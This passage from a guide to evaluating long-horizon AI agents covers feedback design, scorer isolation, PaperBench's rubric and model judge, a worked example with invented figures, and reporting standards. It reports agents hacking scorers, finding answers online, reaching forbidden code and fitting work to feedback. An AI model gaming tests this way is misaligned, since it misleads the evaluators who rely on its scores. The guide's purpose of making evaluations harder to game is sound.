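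Coarser feedback is another way to limit what the agent learns. A scorer can round its replies, add random noise, or report only clear improvements, as the Ladder does. With noise of one percentage point, an agent can't tell from one reply whether a change improved its score by 0.3 points. If it submitted the same file 100 times and averaged the replies, the noise would shrink to 0.1 points. The scorer can prevent this by always giving the same reply to the same file, but an agent could get around this with trivial edits, so noise works best with a submission limit. All these methods also hide small real improvements.

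Feedback can also be informative without helping an agent search for a passing answer. Shaked and Nagisetty suggest pointing to the faulty step without revealing what a correct result looks like. For example, a scorer could report that the agent normalised its data incorrectly, but not how many genes the final list should contain. This requires a check for each step, which is hard to write if there are many valid methods.

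The final score can be much more detailed than the feedback. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that pass-or-fail grading often hid differences between the best agents. The top ten agents on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, have different contest scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests didn't score.

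Hu proposes scoring the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's result and a reference result, with limits on extreme values. On this scale, going from twice as fast to four times as fast earns as much as the first doubling. However, cheating can keep raising the score, as it can on RE-Bench.

### Preventing and finding cheats

Running the scorer on a separate machine stops the agent from editing the tests or reading the answers stored there. If the agent submits only a file of predictions, the scorer also doesn't have to run any of the agent's code. The designer has to build and maintain this separation, and some tasks don't allow it. For example, a scorer can't measure a program's speed from a file of its predictions.

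Isolation can't fix faulty scoring logic. BenchJack showed that popular benchmarks have many kinds of flaws and that finding them takes continuing work. In its January revision, METR removed or redefined almost a third of its original tasks, partly because some were easy to hack or had faulty scorers.

Explicit rules take little effort to add and are sometimes very effective. The ban on using public labels was in Chen, Lau and colleagues' experiment. The rules should cover what the agent may use, what is off limits and how to report a broken task without losing points. But rules can have side effects, as AssistantBench's instruction not to guess did, so a designer should try new wording on a few runs and check whether honest success falls.

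Transcript review can find problems that no one anticipated. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and used language models to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found agents looking up the answers online, and one scaffold that had leaked benchmark data to the agent. They had to discard that scaffold's results after paying for the runs. Reviewing a small batch first could have saved much of the money spent on those runs.

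Reviewers should read failures as well as suspicious successes. Some failures may be due to a crashed tool or an ambiguous instruction, and reviewers who look only for cheats can only correct scores downward. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read every final-test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. METR also treats very uneven results on one task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, as a warning sign, because the environment could be unreliable or agents could be passing the task by guessing.

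### PaperBench: a rubric and a model judge

Some work is too varied for a simple test suite but takes experts too long to grade every time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, grades such work using a detailed rubric and a language model as judge. Agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. For each paper, the agent receives the text and some clarifications from its authors, but may not use their code. It must write its own, along with a script that reruns the experiments.

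Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The rubric is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Some concern whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results match the paper.

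Each requirement is pass or fail, and the score for a branch is the weighted average of its parts. Suppose one contribution has requirements for coding (weight 1), running (weight 1) and results (weight 2). An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result scores (1 + 1) / 4, or 50%. If this contribution carries 60% of the paper's weight and the agent does nothing else, its total score is 30%.

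The agent never sees the rubric, so it can't tailor its work to it. After the run, the evaluators copy its submission to a fresh machine and run its script there, so result files the agent saved earlier don't count. The judge then grades each requirement separately. It doesn't see the source code when it checks whether results match, so a program that merely prints the paper's numbers could pass those requirements, although it should fail the ones about code.

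Starace and colleagues checked the judge's decisions against human grades of replication attempts for five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human grades 83% of the time and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 agreed 84% of the time and cost $830. They also report an F1 score of 0.83 for o3-mini, compared with 0.49 for random grading. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of truly met requirements that it passed.

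An error rate of 17% could still distort results. If the judge misgraded 17% of met requirements and 17% of unmet ones, an agent that met 20% of requirements would score about 30%, and one that met 80% would score about 70%. Grading thousands of requirements wouldn't remove this bias, because the errors don't cancel out.

The judge's real errors must have followed a different pattern, because several models scored below 5% on PaperBench. They couldn't have scored that low if the judge had passed 17% of everything they failed to do. Some of those low scores were partly automatic, since a submission without a script gets zero for execution and results. A judge's accuracy evidently depends on what it is grading, so evaluators should check it on submissions like those in the test. Starace and colleagues also call for testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

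PaperBench combines the rubric with a simple form of transcript review. A program searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and people checked the matches. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those runs' scores to zero. This method can't catch an agent that finds the forbidden code at an unlisted address.

Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, and grading added roughly $1,300. A cheaper version skips the experiments and grades only the code, but o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48, so grading code without running it appears to be a poor substitute for the full evaluation.

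Experts could have graded the submissions more accurately, but Starace and colleagues found that expert grading took tens of hours per paper. Experts should grade without knowing which model or person produced the work, or how much feedback the agent had. They should also grade some human work as a control, as the maintainers in METR's study did.

A cheaper compromise is for experts to grade a random sample and a model to grade everything. The sample shows how often the judge passes requirements that the agent met (s) and requirements that it didn't (f). The evaluator can then estimate the true share as

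(judge's score − f) / (s − f)

If a judge passes 83% of good work (s = 0.83) and 17% of bad work (f = 0.17), a 30% pass rate means that about 20% of the work is actually good. This correction becomes unreliable if the sample is small or the judge tells good work from bad barely better than chance.

### A sample evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how feedback affects an agent on a machine-learning task that takes a skilled person 20 hours. The task is to build a program that detects faults in photographs of circuit boards. The evaluator splits 30,000 labelled photographs into three groups: 19,000 for the agent to use in training, 1,000 for a feedback scorer on a separate machine, and 10,000 held out. All photographs of the same board go in the same group, so the agent can't benefit from having seen a board before.

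The same model and scaffold run under three conditions:

- **No feedback:** the agent learns only whether its file has the right format.
- **Ten scored submissions:** the agent can request its score on the feedback photographs up to ten times.
- **Unlimited scoring:** the agent can request that score as often as it likes.

Everything else stays the same, including the instructions about what counts as good work, the token budget and the 20-hour time limit. Each agent knows how many scores it can request and chooses its own final version. The evaluator saves a copy of the work every two hours and later scores all the final versions, including those from agents that saw no score, on both sets of photographs. Two experts estimate how long each final program would take to repair before a factory could use it, without knowing which condition the program came from.

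With 20 runs per condition, the evaluation might produce these invented averages:

| Condition | Accuracy on feedback photographs | Accuracy on held-out photographs | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 84% | 83% | 60 minutes |
| Ten scored submissions | 88% | 86% | 55 minutes |
| Unlimited scoring | 91% | 87% | 90 minutes |

The held-out column measures the real benefit of feedback. Giving agents ten scores raises held-out accuracy by three points, and unlimited scoring adds one more. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error on each difference is about 1.9 points, so the first gain is probably real but the second could be chance. With three runs per condition, the margin would be 4.8 points and neither gain would be clear.

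The difference between the two accuracy columns measures how much the feedback score is inflated. Agents without feedback could not fit their work to the feedback photographs, so their one-point difference suggests that those photographs are slightly easier. Subtracting that point leaves one point of inflation with ten submissions and three with unlimited scoring. An evaluator who looked only at the feedback photographs would think unlimited scoring added seven points over no feedback, when it added four. Reviewers would have to read the transcripts to find out whether the extra three points came from overfitting or cheating.

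The evaluator can use the saved copies to help explain the three-point benefit from ten scores. For each run without feedback, the evaluator picks the copy with the highest accuracy on the feedback photographs and tests it on the held-out ones. If that raises the average from 83% to 85%, about two of the three points come from choosing a better version, and the remaining point would come from using scores to decide what to try next. This split is rough because a copy may be saved while the agent is partway through a change.

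Repair time reflects problems that accuracy doesn't measure. In the invented results, agents with unlimited scoring write slightly more accurate programs than agents limited to ten scores, but their programs take 35 minutes longer to repair. These agents may have focused on raising the score and neglected documentation or error handling. Repair time is more informative here than the experts' yes-or-no verdicts, because with 20 runs per condition and acceptance rates near 50%, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

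The most important result depends on the evaluation's purpose. A risk assessor would look at held-out accuracy with unlimited scoring. Factory engineers who can test a new program only once every two hours would learn more from the ten-submission runs and their repair times. An evaluator comparing models would run each one under all three conditions.

Computing may cost less than expert review. In Li and colleagues' tests, which had time limits of 2 to 12 hours, the average run cost $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. At those prices, 60 runs would cost about $230 to $5,400, though 20-hour runs could cost more. If each expert spends an hour on each program, the review would take 120 hours. The results would apply only to this task, so a general claim about feedback would require testing many tasks.

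### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. A report on a long-horizon benchmark should state:

- what the agent learned from the scorer, how often, and whether it could read the tests or scoring code;
- what the instructions said about the scoring, forbidden shortcuts and broken tasks;
- whether the last, the best or a chosen submission counted, and who chose it;
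- whether the feedback data and final test data overlapped;
- the model version, scaffold, and limits on time and tokens, with scores at several budgets if possible;
- the number of runs, with the average and the best result given separately;
- how reviewers looked for cheating, how many cases they found, and how the score changes under other counting rules;
- which runs the evaluator excluded or repeated, and why;
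- how well any model judge agreed with people on similar work;
- what feedback the people in the human baseline received.

The gap between models can depend on whether average or best results are compared. In Li and colleagues' tests, the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.122 in the best of three runs. Weaker models could often produce good work, but did so less reliably. Model versions also need care, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name.

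In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators doing risk assessments to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can later test this by trying to get a higher score from the same model.
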